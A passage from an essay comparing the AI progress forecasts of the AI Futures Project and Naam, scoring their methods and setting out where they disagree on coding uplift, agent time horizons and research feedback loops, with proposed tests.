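| Level or trend? | Partial: projects a trend to a finishing line set by judgement | Fail: uses the zero on Anthropic's chart without the rapid rise below it |
| What would change their mind? | Pass: grades old predictions and publishes revised dates | Partial: says he may be wrong and asks for better data |

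The AI Futures Project is somewhat more open than Naam, but this doesn't make its dates more likely to be right. A forecaster can publish every assumption and still choose the wrong doubling time. Naam has better evidence of what agents could do without people in 2026, and the project's forecasters have thought more carefully about what might change.

### Where they really disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. Kokotajlo's coding uplift of 2 is about people working with AI, while Naam's 15-minute horizon is about AI working alone. Both can be right, because an engineer can be several times faster with an agent that fails one short task in five, as long as she notices the failures quickly.

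An automated coder also doesn't require a runaway loop. Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answer, including parts of software development. An AI company might prefer its agents to its engineers in 2028 and still need as much effort to develop each new model as it did for the last.

They disagree about whether AI will soon be able to do the tasks that still need a person. The AI Futures forecasters expect AI to learn those tasks as it becomes more capable. Naam thinks long research projects will keep exposing AI's unreliability. If OpenAI's 80% horizon reaches several days by the end of 2027, Naam's main evidence will no longer hold. If the horizon is still about 15 minutes while engineers keep getting faster, the forecasters will have to explain why uplift is a good guide to what AI can do without people.

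Kokotajlo's numbers also imply that uplift at the leading AI companies should be about 6 by August 2027. A trial could test this by randomly assigning engineers at one of these companies to do the same tasks with or without AI. An uplift of 3 would be a large gain for the engineers but would mean that progress was well behind his forecast.

They also disagree about how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is more difficult to test. METR's measurements at Anthropic could partly test it. If Claude takes over much more of the research in 2027 and the company's pace stays at about twice the old rate, ideas are probably getting harder to find fast enough to cancel out the extra effort, as Naam would expect. If the pace rises to four times the old rate without a matching rise in spending, his estimate of the loop is probably too low.
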